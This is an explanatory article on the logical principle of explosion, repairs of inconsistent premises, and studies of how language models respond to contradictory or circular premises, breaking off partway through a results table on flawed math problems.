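# Reasoning after a contradiction, and how chain-of-thought steps are checked

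## What a contradiction does to a line of reasoning

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers first got models to write this reasoning by prompting them. Islam, Ameen and Hamid recount in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) that models did better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems when the examples in the prompt showed worked steps, and that later work found that simply telling models to think step by step could help too. Developers have since trained models such as Phi-4-reasoning to produce long chains without such prompts.

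A chain of thought roughly resembles a derivation in logic. It starts from premises and adds statements, each of which should follow from the earlier ones. In logic, a conclusion follows from premises, or is entailed by them, when no situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Statements are consistent when they can all be true together. A solver is a program that decides, where it can, whether formal statements are consistent or entail another statement, and it reports consistent ones as "satisfiable". The plainest kind of inconsistency is an explicit contradiction, where a statement and its negation are both stated or derived in the same line of reasoning.

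Most errors in a derivation, such as a wrong sum, affect only the steps that depend on them. A contradiction does more damage, at least in classical logic, the logic of textbooks and nearly all mathematics, because contradictory premises entail every statement. Logicians call this the principle of explosion, or *ex contradictione quodlibet*. It follows from the definition of entailment, which says that premises entail a conclusion if no situation makes all the premises true and the conclusion false. Since no situation makes contradictory premises all true, they entail any conclusion. After a contradiction, a chain can therefore continue for pages with every step formally valid but no support for its conclusions, and a program that tests only whether each step follows from the earlier ones will find no error.

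### The proof in three lines

There is also a proof that uses only everyday steps. Suppose a derivation contains both X2 and its negation, not-X2, and let Q be any statement, such as "the moon is made of cheese."

1. X2 holds, so "X2 or Q" holds. (An "or" statement needs only one true side.)
2. But not-X2 holds as well.
3. So the true side must be Q.

William of Soissons, a logician in twelfth-century Paris, seems to have found this argument first. It is now usually named after C. I. Lewis, who found it independently in the twentieth century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996).

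The last step is called disjunctive syllogism, and people use it all the time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic*, someone looking for Ann knows that she is either in the museum or at the concert, learns that she is not in the museum, and concludes that she is at the concert. Anyone who wants to block explosion has to give up something, and many give up this step even though it seems sound. The Cologne School did so in the late fifteenth century. Their modern successors work on paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement. Giving up disjunctive syllogism also affects "if", as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains. Classical logic treats "if A then B" as shorthand for "not-A or B", so whoever drops disjunctive syllogism also loses the step from A and "if A then B"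 to B, and must find a new account of "if".

The three-line proof is circular in the usual formal systems of natural deduction, as Paulson (2024) points out in *Contradictions and the Principle of Explosion*. To get Q from "X2 or Q", a reasoner must derive Q from each side separately. The Q side is immediate. The X2 side contradicts not-X2, and the only way from that contradiction to Q is explosion, which these systems have built in. Paulson still finds the informal version of the proof fairly convincing. The argument from the definition of entailment avoids the circularity, but it will persuade only those who accept the definition. Abelard, in the twelfth century, held that in a proper consequence the sense of the premises must contain that of the conclusion. On that account, a conclusion about cheese does not follow from X2 and not-X2.

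Valid explosive proofs are also useless. The philosopher Mark Colyvan illustrated this with a mock proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem about the zeros of a certain function. His proof is that the set of all sets that are not members of themselves both is and is not a member of itself, and therefore the Riemann hypothesis is true.

### One conflict and its four repairs

A small example, adapted from the benchmark that Islam and colleagues built, makes the damage easy to trace. It has nine premises:

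- X0.
- If X0 then X1. If X1 then X2. If X2 then X3. If X3 then X4. If X4 then X5.
- Not-X2.
- Y0. If Y0 then Y1.

In the benchmark, the letters stand for random, meaningless tokens, because alphabetical labels had revealed the order of the chain in earlier prototypes. The benchmark also includes the rule about Y0 and Y1 as a distraction, but leaves out the fact Y0. Adding that fact lets a reasoner conclude Y1. Islam and colleagues denied X2 even though their question concerns X5, because a model could detect "X5 is false" by matching words against the question. To detect that not-X2 is a problem, it first has to derive X1 from X0, and then X2 from X1.

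Classical logic gives no guidance here. The nine premises entail both X5 and not-X5, so they also entail both Y1 and not-Y1, even though nothing about the Ys is in dispute. A sensible reader identifies which premises conflict and which conclusions depend on them.

Researchers on databases and knowledge bases have made this precise with two notions, conflict sets and repairs. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) defines both. A conflict set is a group of premises that cannot all be true, but that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. A repair is a consistent part of the whole that becomes inconsistent if any omitted premise is put back. The example has exactly one conflict set, which consists of X0, the rule from X0 to X1, the rule from X1 to X2, and not-X2. Each repair therefore leaves out one of those four premises and keeps the example's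 other eight.

| Premise left out | What the repair entails about X0, X1 and X2 | Does X5 follow? | Does Y1 follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X0 | all three false | no | yes |
| If X0 then X1 | X0 true, X1 and X2 false | no | yes |
| If X1 then X2 | X0 and X1 true, X2 false | no | yes |
| Not-X2 | all three true | yes | yes |

(The 2026 paper works with knowledge bases whose general rules are fixed, so that a repair may discard only individual facts. On that stricter reading the conflict set shrinks to X0 and not-X2 and there are two repairs. Y1 follows in both and X5 in one.)

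*Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) sets out three standards for how much the repairs must agree on a conclusion. The loosest requires the conclusion to follow from at least one repair, and X5 passes. A stricter one requires it to follow from every repair, which rules out X5 and keeps Y1. The strictest requires it to follow from only the premises that all repairs share, and Y1 still passes because Y0 and its rule belong to every repair. The two stricter standards can give different results. For example, every repair entails "X0 or not-X2" because every repair contains at least one of X0 and not-X2, but the shared premises include neither and do not entail the statement.

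The number of repairs depends on how the premises are written, so "one repair in four" does not mean that X5 has a 25 per cent chance of being true. Merging the first two rules into a single "if X0 then X2" leaves only three repairs, while splitting the path from X0 to X2 into ten rules gives twelve. Repairs also don't show which premise is false. Pinder (2017), in *A normative argument against explosion*, makes the general point that logic alone cannot identify the false member of an inconsistent set. A reasoner needs other grounds, such as knowing that the source of not-X2 is unreliable.

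The method also scales poorly. With nine premises, anyone can list the repairs by hand, but no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case for large knowledge bases. Deciding whether a conclusion follows in every repair is coNP-complete, even in the deliberately simple logics that the 2026 paper considers.

### Where contradictions come from

A reasoner that runs into X2 and not-X2 should do different things depending on how the pair got there.

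Sometimes the premises conflict from the start, as in the example. Large stores of information are prone to this because data-entry operators make mistakes and sources disagree. Cleaning up the data does not reliably remove the conflicts, because no general algorithm detects every logical falsehood. In this case the reasoner has made no mistake, but it needs to report the conflict and work around it.

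A contradiction can also come from a mistake in the chain of thought, even when the premises are consistent. Without not-X2, for example, the remaining eight premises are consistent. If a model derives X2 from them but writes "since X2 is false" eleven lines later, the two lines shouldn't count as equal evidence, because only the first follows from the premises. The remedy is to remove the mistaken line and everything that depends on it.

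Translation can also introduce contradictions. Many tools that check reasoning work on formulas, so a language model first has to translate ordinary sentences into a formal language, which is called autoformalisation. Suppose the original sentence is "without X1, X2 is false" and the model translates it as not-X2. The formulas can then contradict each other even though the original text is consistent. Deciding which premise to give up won't help, because the author never asserted not-X2. A loose translation can also hide a contradiction that is in the original text.

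Finally, a reasoner may produce a contradiction on purpose. Proof by contradiction, or *reductio ad absurdum*, starts from an assumption that the reasoner wants to refute. This time, the premises are the rules from X0 to X1 and from X1 to X2, together with not-X2. X0 is no longer a premise, but the reasoner assumes it for the sake of argument and derives X1, then X2, which contradicts not-X2. The reasoner therefore withdraws X0 and concludes not-X0.

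These are the same four statements that made up the conflict set, but X0 is now assumed for the sake of argument instead of asserted, which makes the contradiction harmless. The contradiction holds only under that assumption. The reasoner uses it to reject X0, not to derive unrelated conclusions, and is left with consistent premises. The technique also doesn't depend on explosion. Relevant logics, a family of paraconsistent logics that require a real connection between premises and conclusion, reject explosion but still allow this kind of proof, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Pinder even presents an argument against explosion as a proof by contradiction, in which the assumption to refute is that explosion is valid.

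A proof by contradiction also requires the background premises to be consistent already. If X0 is back among them, a reasoner can assume not-Q, derive X2 and not-X2 without using that assumption, and conclude that not-Q is refuted. This is another way to get explosion, and classical systems permit it. A relevant logician would object that the contradiction cannot count against an assumption that wasn't used to derive it. Anyone checking a proof by contradiction should therefore ask whether the assumption was used to derive the contradiction.

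### What premises entail and what a reasoner should infer

Explosion is a claim about what contradictory premises entail, not about whether someone who holds them should believe Q. Harman argued in *Logic and Reasoning* (1984) that people confuse the two because they think of reasoning as a kind of proof. On his view, reasoning is a procedure for changing one's mind, and it removes beliefs as well as adding them. Someone who believes p and "if p then q" need not come to believe q. If q is absurd, it may be better to drop p. If q is trivial, believing it adds clutter, and a finite mind has no room for all the trivial consequences of its beliefs. Someone who finds an inconsistency among their beliefs and sees no quick way to resolve it should, at least sometimes, put up with it "while trying to keep it fairly isolated". That is a good informal description of containing a contradiction, which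 means keeping it from affecting conclusions that do not depend on it.

Opponents of explosion think that the isolation belongs in the logic. Their favourite case is Niels Bohr's model of the atom. Bohr had electrons circling the nucleus without radiating energy, while Maxwell's equations, which were also part of his theory, require an electron in such an orbit to radiate. The theory was inconsistent. Physicists drew some conclusions from it, though certainly not all conclusions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that whatever form of inference they were using must arguably have been paraconsistent. (That does not commit anybody to true contradictions. Dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, is a separate and much bolder claim.)

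Concluding from cases like this that explosion is invalid requires a principle connecting entailment with belief. The principle that people ought to believe whatever their beliefs entail fails, for Harman's reasons. Steinberger (2016), in *Explosion and the normativity of logic*, examined the alternatives and found none that worked. Pinder thinks one does work: if a person's beliefs entail Q, the person has a defeasible reason (one that other considerations may outweigh) to believe Q.

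Pinder's test case is Sandy, who has double-booked herself without realising it. She believes both that she is going to the theatre on Monday night and that she is not. She has no interest in Icelandic history, and nothing else she believes bears on it. If explosion is valid, her contradictory beliefs give her a reason to believe that Sveinn Björnsson is a former President of Iceland, and an equally good reason to believe that he is not. Pinder holds that she has no reason to believe either claim, and he blames explosion for implying that she does. He offers this as a strategy for non-dialetheists who want to reject explosion, and says that a single article could not settle the matter.

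Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, accepts explosion but denies that it has any such consequence for Sandy. He starts with the connecting principle, which implies both that every belief has something in its favour merely because somebody holds it and that reasons carry over to all logical consequences, including those the person has never noticed. Each idea has defenders, but Sgaravatti knows of nobody who has explicitly defended the two together.

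Even if the principle is right and Sandy has a reason to believe something about Iceland, she can't put that reason to use. To base a belief on an argument, she has to respond to its form, and anyone who grasps this form can see that it would have supported the opposite conclusion just as easily. A belief reached in this way would be unsafe, in the philosophical sense that the same method could easily have produced a falsehood. Sgaravatti calls such reasons inert because they disappear as soon as anyone tries to use them. The same point explains why physicists did not infer everything from Bohr's inconsistent theory. They try to form beliefs in moderately reliable ways, and this explanation requires no change to classical logic.

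Pinder had objected to reasons that nobody can use because they are superfluous, make no difference to what anyone ought to think, and are not reasons that the person would recognise. Sgaravatti agrees, but replies that Pinder's own principle introduces such reasons too. Some consequences of our beliefs are presumably too complex for a human mind to entertain, yet under the principle, we have reason to believe them. Sgaravatti prefers to reject the principle.

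The reply is persuasive about Sandy but less reassuring about long derivations. Sgaravatti himself sets aside the case where an argument is so complex that a person may exploit an inconsistency without ever noticing. He says that a theorist who considers only the person's own perspective cannot call the resulting belief absurd, but one who cares about reliability will still find fault with it. This case matters most for chains of thought. A solver that combines formulas has no way to detect that a step is suspicious, and experiments are needed to find out whether a language model would notice.

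Giving up explosion is not a complete defence either, because most paraconsistent logicians still allow classical reasoning wherever they take the context to be consistent. Sgaravatti points out that if they are wrong about the context, any conclusion follows again.

The two camps are closer than their disagreement over validity suggests. Wittgenstein proposed in a lecture that people should simply not draw conclusions from a contradiction. Alan Turing, who was in the audience, replied that one could still reach any conclusion without going through the contradiction. In the example, classical logic permits "if X2 then Q" from not-X2, since a conditional with a false first part counts as true. Combining this with the first two rules gives "if X0 then Q". X0 is a premise, so Q follows. No line of that derivation asserts X2, so a program that scans for explicit contradictions would not flag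 it.

Sgaravatti, defending classical logic, suggests a better rule in the same spirit, which is to draw from an inconsistent set only what you could also draw from some consistent part of it. The preservationists, a school of paraconsistent logicians founded by Ray Jennings and Peter Schotch, also recommend reasoning from consistent subsets of the premises. Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor had based a consequence relation on largest consistent subsets in 1970, which are the repairs in the table above.

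The rule blocks the derivation of Q, since no repair entails Q. But it still permits both X0, which three of the repairs contain, and not-X0, which follows from the remaining one. A reasoner who adopts the rule must therefore avoid combining conclusions from different repairs.

### Two questions for any reasoner

Whether or not one accepts explosion, one can test whether a reasoner has localised a conflict by asking separately about a conclusion that depends on the conflict and one that does not. A conclusion depends on the conflict when the premises outside the conflict set are not enough to entail it. In the example, X5 depends on the conflict because it needs X0 and the first two rules, while Y1 is independent of it because it needs only Y0 and its own rule.

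| What the reasoner does | Does X5 follow? | Does Y1 follow? |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooks not-X2 | yes | yes |
| Applies classical logic to all nine premises | yes, and so does not-X5 | yes, and so does not-Y1 |
| Finds the conflict and stops answering | no answer | no answer |
| Localises the conflict | only if not-X2 is given up | yes |

Both questions are needed. A reasoner that declines to affirm X5 may have understood exactly what is wrong or may have given up on all the premises, and its answer about Y1 shows which. A reasoner that affirms Y1 may still have missed the conflict, which its answer about X5 would show. Detecting explosion also requires asking about the negations, because a reasoner that affirms Y1 seems to be reasoning correctly until it also affirms not-Y1.

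The benchmark behind the example asks only whether X5 is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate", and scores "Indeterminate" as correct. Islam and colleagues describe this as a convention of their benchmark, since in classical logic contradictory premises entail X5 and every other statement. They also note that their prompt doesn't include an instruction to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. A model may therefore give that answer because it traced the conflict to X2, or just because it failed to make sense of the premises.

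The entry "only if not-X2 is given up" requires more of a reasoner than a refusal does, because the reasoner has to know which premises X5 depends on. A program can keep dependency records as it goes, linking each conclusion to its premises. Another approach is a four-valued logic, in which a statement can count as both true and false without affecting Y1.

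## Language models given premises that contradict each other

The example with the Xs and Ys comes from the last of three tests that Islam and colleagues gave to sixteen open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. In the first test, the premises are only the fact X0 and a chain of rules, and the question asks whether the statement at the end of the chain is true. The length of the chain doubles repeatedly, from one rule up to 128. The second test uses a chain of four rules and mixes in up to 128 irrelevant ones. The third uses a chain of five rules and adds the premise that X2 is false, either before all the rules or after them.

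The prompt has the same wording each time. It calls the model "a flawless logical reasoning engine", tells it to rely only on the rules, and asks it to finish with one word: True, False or Indeterminate. A program reads that last word and ignores any chain of thought before it.

Seven of the models are instruction-tuned, meaning their developers trained them to follow requests, and they usually answer straight away. The other nine are reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering. Phi-4-reasoning-plus counts as two of the nine because it ran on two machines. All sixteen are small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

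On clean chains of 128 rules, the seven instruction-tuned models made no mistakes. Most of the reasoning models scored between 95 and 100 per cent, but DeepSeek-R1 14B scored 85 per cent and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B scored 70 per cent. Adding irrelevant rules lowered scores modestly. The lowest score with 128 irrelevant rules was 80 per cent, though DeepSeek-R1 14B dropped to 65 per cent with 64 irrelevant rules.

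With X2 denied, the instruction-tuned models almost never gave the benchmark's expected answer, "Indeterminate". The five smaller ones scored 0 out of 40 each, usually because they followed the chain and answered "True". The two larger ones each attempted 320 puzzles, with up to 128 irrelevant rules. Gemma 3 27B got none right and Mistral Small 3.2 24B got one. At 95 per cent confidence, a score of 0 out of 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9 per cent, and 0 out of 320 with a rate of up to about 1 per cent.

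The reasoning models did better but varied a lot:

| Reasoning model | "Indeterminate" overall | 95% confidence interval | Denial of X2 comes first | Denial of X2 comes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 72.5% | 57–84% | 75% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 72.5% | 57–84% | 55% | 90% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, smaller machine | 71.4% | 36–92% | 71.4% | no valid trials |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 67.5% | 52–80% | 50% | 85% |
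| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 62.5% | 47–76% | 50% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 52.5% | 38–67% | higher | lower |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, larger machine | 47.5% | 33–63% | higher | lower |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 42.5% | 29–58% | 25% | 60% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 7.5% | 3–20% | 10% | 5% |

The intervals are wide because most rows are based on only 40 puzzles. The first Phi-4 row uses seven, because the other 33 trials hit limits on text length and Islam and colleagues excluded them. On the larger machine, Phi-4 scored 47.5 per cent on 40 puzzles, which is a good reason not to read the table as a ranking.

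The position of the denial affected the models' answers, but not always in the same direction. Four of the smaller reasoning models answered "Indeterminate" much more often when the denial came last, close to the question, which looks like a bias towards recent text. However, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on the larger machine showed the opposite pattern, and gpt-oss showed hardly any effect. The order of premises does not change what they entail, so any such effect is a flaw in the reasoner.

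### What an answer of "True" shows

Gemma 3 27B scored 100 per cent on the clean chains, 100 per cent with irrelevant rules and zero on the contradictory premises. A program that ignored the prompt and always printed "True" would get the same scores, because "True" is the correct answer throughout the first two tests and never in the third. A preference for one word could therefore produce the whole pattern, as Islam and colleagues acknowledge in calling for a version with balanced answers. This makes the near-perfect scores on 128-step chains weaker evidence of deduction than they look. Some of the instruction-tuned models can't have answered "True" every time, though, since Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4-mini made mistakes when there were many irrelevant rules.

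A model that did read the premises might answer "True" for different reasons, and the benchmark marks the same error in each case. The model might have overlooked not-X2. It might have applied classical logic, under which the contradictory premises entail both "True" and "False". Or it might have detected the conflict and dropped not-X2, which is one of the example's four repairs, because it treated a single denial as less credible than a fact and five rules that fit together.

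An answer of "Indeterminate" is ambiguous too, since a confused model may choose it as readily as one that traced the conflict to X2. Every reasoning model got at least 95 per cent right on short clean chains, so the extra premise must have contributed to the change in their answers. This is some evidence that they were responding to the contradiction, but they could have changed their answers without locating the conflict. A model that answered "Indeterminate" whenever the words "is false" appeared would get full marks. The benchmark has no control for this, such as a puzzle whose extra premise is a harmless denial of Y1.

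The benchmark therefore measures how often a model abstains on X5. It cannot distinguish explosion from localisation without questions about Y1 and its negation.

The two groups of models also differed in their token limits, so the gap between their scores can't be attributed to training alone. Islam and colleagues allowed the instruction-tuned models 128 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and the reasoning models up to 8,192. But a higher limit is not enough by itself to produce a good score. Versions of Gemma 4 12B were in both groups, and the one with space for a long chain of thought still got only 3 out of 40.

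The benchmark included no instructions for handling conflicting premises, so models had to guess, and it included no frontier model. Islam and colleagues leave open whether larger systems would do better. The zeros are therefore not a finding about the leading models of 2026.

### When the prompt offers a word for the conflict

In an earlier test, reported in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave ten models contradictory descriptions of fictional places and asked for the relative position of two of them. They did instruct the models to output "INCONSISTENT" if the information was contradictory. The descriptions gave the distance and direction from one place to the next, for example "5 units east and 2 units north". With 20 places, 19 such steps are enough to fix the whole map. A twentieth closes a loop, and if the steps around the loop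 do not lead back to the start, no map fits the description.

The same ten models had also answered questions about a consistent map described step by step. Setting the two results side by side gives a better idea of what the test measures:

| Model | Errors on the consistent map (east–west / north–south) | Reported the contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0% / 3% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 6% / 6% | 91% |
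| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% / 26% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 55% / 57% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 81% / 74% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 80% / 73% | 31% |
| Qwen2 7B | 74% / 84% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 73% / 72% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 83% / 75% | 12% |
| Llama 3 8B | 76% / 77% | 9% |

The models that could follow a consistent description were also the ones that noticed an impossible one. This makes sense, because a reader who cannot add up the steps has no way to find out that they fail to cancel. (The relationship isn't perfectly tidy. Several error rates are well above the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, so some models were probably reading directions backwards, a mistake that Lin and colleagues found in their case studies. A model that reversed every direction would get the map wrong and could still detect the loop.)

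The instruction probably explains less of the difference between this test and the Logic Chain than one might expect. Two models were given both tests, and both did worse with the instruction. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama 8B went from 72.5 per cent on the Logic Chain to 31 per cent here, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B from 62.5 to 41. Among the instruction-tuned models, Llama 3 8B reported 9 per cent of the contradictions, while the closely related Llama 3.1 8B had scored zero on the Logic Chain. An explicit option may help such models a little, but it clearly doesn't turn a model that misses conflicts into one that finds them. The two highest scores belong to models that Islam and colleagues did not test.

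These comparisons are loose, since adding up twenty steps on a map is harder than following two rules from X0 to X2. The difficulty of the arithmetic may well hide a real benefit from the instruction. Measuring that benefit would require giving the same model the same premises with and without the instruction.

The instruction does make failures easier to interpret. A "True" on the Logic Chain may come from a model that decided to drop not-X2. When GPT-4o answers "northeast" after a request to report contradictions, that excuse is gone, and it has either missed the conflict or disregarded the instruction. (Models sometimes do notice a conflict in their chain of thought and then fail to report it.)

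Successes are harder to interpret because Lin and colleagues report no results for consistent descriptions under the prompt that offered "INCONSISTENT". A model that always gave this answer would have scored 100 per cent. I would not expect o4-mini to do this, since it handled the consistent map well under the ordinary prompt, but its false-alarm rate is unknown. All 380 test items may also be questions about one impossible map, since 380 is the number of ordered pairs among 20 places.

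### Contradictions that are not there

False alarms are common on at least one kind of problem. For example, speaker A says that B is telling the truth, B says that C is lying, and C says that A is lying and B is telling the truth. These statements are consistent and have exactly one solution. A and B must have the same status, which makes C's claim false, so C is lying, and A and B are telling the truth. The statements can look like a paradox because anyone who tries to work out A's status by looking up B's, then C's, then A's again will never reach an answer.

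In *Phantom Paradoxes*, Bae (2026) gave four open instruction-tuned models 56 circular systems of this kind. The prompt defined four possible answers, including "INCONSISTENT" for systems that no assignment of true and false can satisfy. Every system had exactly one solution, so "INCONSISTENT" was always wrong. For comparison, Bae made a non-circular version of each system by replacing some of the references with their values in the solution. This kept the correct answer and most of the wording the same.

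| Model | Called the circular version inconsistent | Called the version without a circle inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 13% | 1% |

The circle added an average of 31 percentage points (confidence interval 26 to 36). The models answered 32 per cent of the circular versions correctly and 72 per cent of the others. For Llama 3.2 11B alone, the difference could be due to chance, mostly because it also called so many of the ordinary systems inconsistent.

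Bae found a 37-point gap between circular and non-circular systems even when the two were about equally predictable to each model as text, so the gap is probably not just a result of models handling odd text badly. Replacing true and false utterances with registers that are on or off also made little difference.

Bae concludes that the models treat a circle of truth claims as a sign of contradiction when they cannot settle it step by step. Difficulty does not explain these false alarms. When Bae rewrote the same systems as constraints on bits, so that no statement referred to the truth of another, the models got only 18 per cent right but called 9 per cent inconsistent. Their most common mistake was to say that the answer was undetermined.

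This heuristic also makes the models look better at detecting contradictions than they are. The study included 36 circular systems that had no solution, and the models correctly called them inconsistent 64 per cent of the time. But they also said this about 43 per cent of the circular systems that did have solutions. When the unsolvable systems were presented as constraints, the rate of correct "INCONSISTENT" answers fell to 16 per cent. A test made up only of contradictory items would have shown only the 64 per cent, which is why the lack of controls in the relations test matters.

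Bae also tried to read the answer to each puzzle from the models' internal activations. For each model, he found a direction that separates true arithmetic statements from false ones, and applied it before the model had written anything. This worked moderately well on the versions without a circle, with scores between 0.69 and 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the circular versions it was no better than chance. It was also close to chance on the constraint versions, yet the models seldom called those inconsistent. So a missing answer alone doesn't make a model call a puzzle inconsistent, and the circle seems to be needed as well. The evidence is correlational, and a model could store the answer in a form this method cannot read.

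Another error is to confuse a statement with contradictory content, which is merely false, with a system that has no consistent assignment of truth values. Qwen3-VL made this error on all eight sentences of one type in a small English set, calling them inconsistent. The type reads, "Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false." The sentence claims something impossible, so it is simply false. A checker that made the same error would object to every chain of thought that mentions a contradiction in order to reject it.

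The four models are small or middling by current standards, and none is a specialised reasoning model. The most accurate, Qwen3-VL, showed one of the two weakest effects. Individual answers were also unstable. When Bae repeated 256 of them one at a time instead of in batches, with the model always choosing its most likely next token, only 175 stayed the same. The gap between circular and non-circular systems remained. But Islam and colleagues ran each prompt only once, which is a reason to put little weight on a difference of two or three puzzles.

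### Exceptions and real conflicts

Ordinary generalisations can also cause false alarms. "Birds fly" is true even though penguins don't, so a flightless bird is an exception rather than a contradiction. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how 28 models from 2023 and 2024 reason with such generalisations. The models had to identify which conclusions can be drawn provisionally and withdrawn if more information arrives.

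Two of the paper's patterns contain conflicting information. In the first, the Nixon Diamond, Quakers are pacifists, Republicans are not pacifists, and Nixon is both a Quaker and a Republican. The two generalisations support opposite conclusions, so the right response is to infer nothing about whether Nixon is a pacifist. The Claude models that did well overall scored above 80 per cent on this pattern, while the GPT-4 family ranged from below chance to perfect. (GPT-4o's result is unclear because the paper reports it as 100 per cent in one passage and at or below chance in another.) In the second, easier pattern, birds fly and Tweety is a bird, but Tweety does not fly. Models should not infer that Tweety flies, and on average they got this right 87 per cent of the time.

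The models had more trouble keeping an exception from affecting other individuals. If a reasoner is told that dogs have tails, that David and Chuck are dogs, and that Chuck has no tail, it should still provisionally infer that David has one. Average accuracy was 59 per cent, compared with 81 per cent when the premises did not mention Chuck. In one chain of thought, Gemini 1.5 Flash considered a hummingbird called Frank that doesn't drink nectar. It treated this exception as a contradiction, saying that Frank "contradicts the general statement that hummingbirds drink nectar", and so declined to infer that another hummingbird, Henry, drinks it.

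Asking for a chain of thought lowered accuracy by 11 points on average among models that scored above 75 per cent without one, though a few improved. Kirkpatrick and Sterken's reading of the mistakes suggests one reason is that models treated "dogs have a tail" as "all dogs have a tail", which Chuck really would contradict.

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also ran eight of their patterns with "all" written into the rule, and asked whether the conclusion "deductively" follows. They did this to find out whether models distinguish strict rules from loose ones. But in three of the patterns the change makes the premises contradict each other, which gives an accidental test of how models treat contradictory premises. In classical logic the right answer is "yes" in every row below. (The examples use dogs throughout, although the study varied the subject.)

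| What the premises add to "all dogs have a tail" | Conclusion | Do the premises conflict? | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| David is a dog | David has a tail | no | 75% |
| Tom has no tail | Tom is not a dog | no | 69% |
| David is a dog, plus an irrelevant fact about him | David has a tail | no | 68% |
| David is a dog, plus an irrelevant rule | David has a tail | no | 65% |
| David and Chuck are dogs, and Chuck may be an exception | David has a tail | arguably | 38% |
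| David and Chuck are dogs, Chuck has no tail, and an irrelevant fact about David | David has a tail | yes | 32% |
| David and Chuck are dogs, and Chuck has no tail | David has a tail | yes | 30% |
| David is a dog and has no tail | David has a tail | yes | 7% |

Kirkpatrick and Sterken read the low scores as inconsistent treatment of "all". In the table, agreement is around 70 per cent when the premises are consistent and 32 per cent or less when they contradict each other, so another possible explanation is that the models detected the contradiction and did not draw a conclusion from it. Whatever the cause, they were not applying the principle of explosion, which would require "yes" in the last row as well as the first.

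The last row also helps to interpret the Logic Chain results. Instruction-tuned models answered "True" in that task despite a contradictory premise, whereas 93 per cent of the answers in the last row were "no". In the dog example, the premises deny the statement in the question, so a model can reject it by matching words. Islam and colleagues prevented this by denying X2 and asking about X5. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the results fit the simple view that models detect a contradiction when it is explicit and often fail to detect one that they have to derive.

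None of the four studies tests localisation, because none includes a question about a conclusion that is independent of the conflict. Whether David has a tail depends on the rule about all dogs, which the premises about Chuck put in dispute. A reasoner who localised the conflict perfectly could therefore decline to answer, and so could one who had given up on all the premises. One pattern in Kirkpatrick and Sterken comes close. It states that dogs are hairy, that dogs have four legs, and that Fido is a three-legged dog, and the right inference is that Fido is hairy. They did not test a version with "all", and even in that version "Fido is a dog" would belong to the conflict set, so his hair would be in doubt along with his legs. A clean test would add that all cats have whiskers and that Felix is a cat, then ask whether Felix has whiskers.

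## Contradictory word problems: noticing a conflict and reporting it

Every model in the map test was told to report contradictions, so the test could not show how much the instruction helped. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* by giving fifteen models the same flawed mathematics problems twice, once as plain questions and once with a request to check the premises and report any errors. The plain version is closer to everyday use, since few people add such a request.

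In one example, a small library has 50 books. Half are in English, 10 per cent are in German and the rest are in Spanish. A later sentence gives the German share as 20 per cent, and the question is how many books are in Spanish. One response ignores the second percentage, counts 25 English and 5 German books, and answers 20. Another points out that the two percentages conflict, uses 20 per cent because it comes later, and answers 15.

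Li and colleagues count only the second response as a critique. Its choice of percentage is no better justified than the choice in the first response, since coming later doesn't make a sentence more likely to be true. But the reader can see that there was a choice and can correct it.

### How the flaws got into the problems

Li and colleagues took sound grade-school word problems, Chinese college-entrance questions and olympiad problems, and had GPT-4.1 insert four types of flaw. The resulting set has 100 problems for each type of flaw at each of the three levels, or 1,200 in all.

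In two of the types, the premises contradict each other. In the direct type, GPT-4.1 rewrote one premise and inserted the new version at a random place, keeping the original, as in the library problem. In the indirect type, it derived a consequence of several premises, altered it and inserted the altered version. In one problem, twenty dozen cups cost $1,200 less than half a dozen plates at $6,000 each, which comes to $145 a cup. According to the inserted sentence, 240 cups cost $28,800, or $120 a cup. A model has to do arithmetic to find this conflict, much as it has to derive X2 in the Logic Chain.

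The other two types have consistent premises but a wrong step in a worked solution. The model must either finish the solution or answer an unrelated question about it.

Another model, o3-mini, judged the responses. Its prompt included the location of the flaw and instructions to accept only responses that identified that flaw. Vague complaints and correct answers without comment did not count, so a model could not score well by calling everything inconsistent, as it could in the map test. However, Li and colleagues never added the request to sound problems, so they can't say how often it leads models to report flaws that aren't there.

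### What the request changed

The table shows ten of the fifteen models. The percentages cover all four types of flaw and all three levels, but the response lengths, in tokens, cover only the grade-school problems.

| Model | Reported the flaw unasked | Reported it when asked to check | Length, sound problem | Length, flawed problem | Length, flawed problem with request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
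| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% | 311 | 543 | 560 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% | 1,116 | 1,665 | 1,786 |
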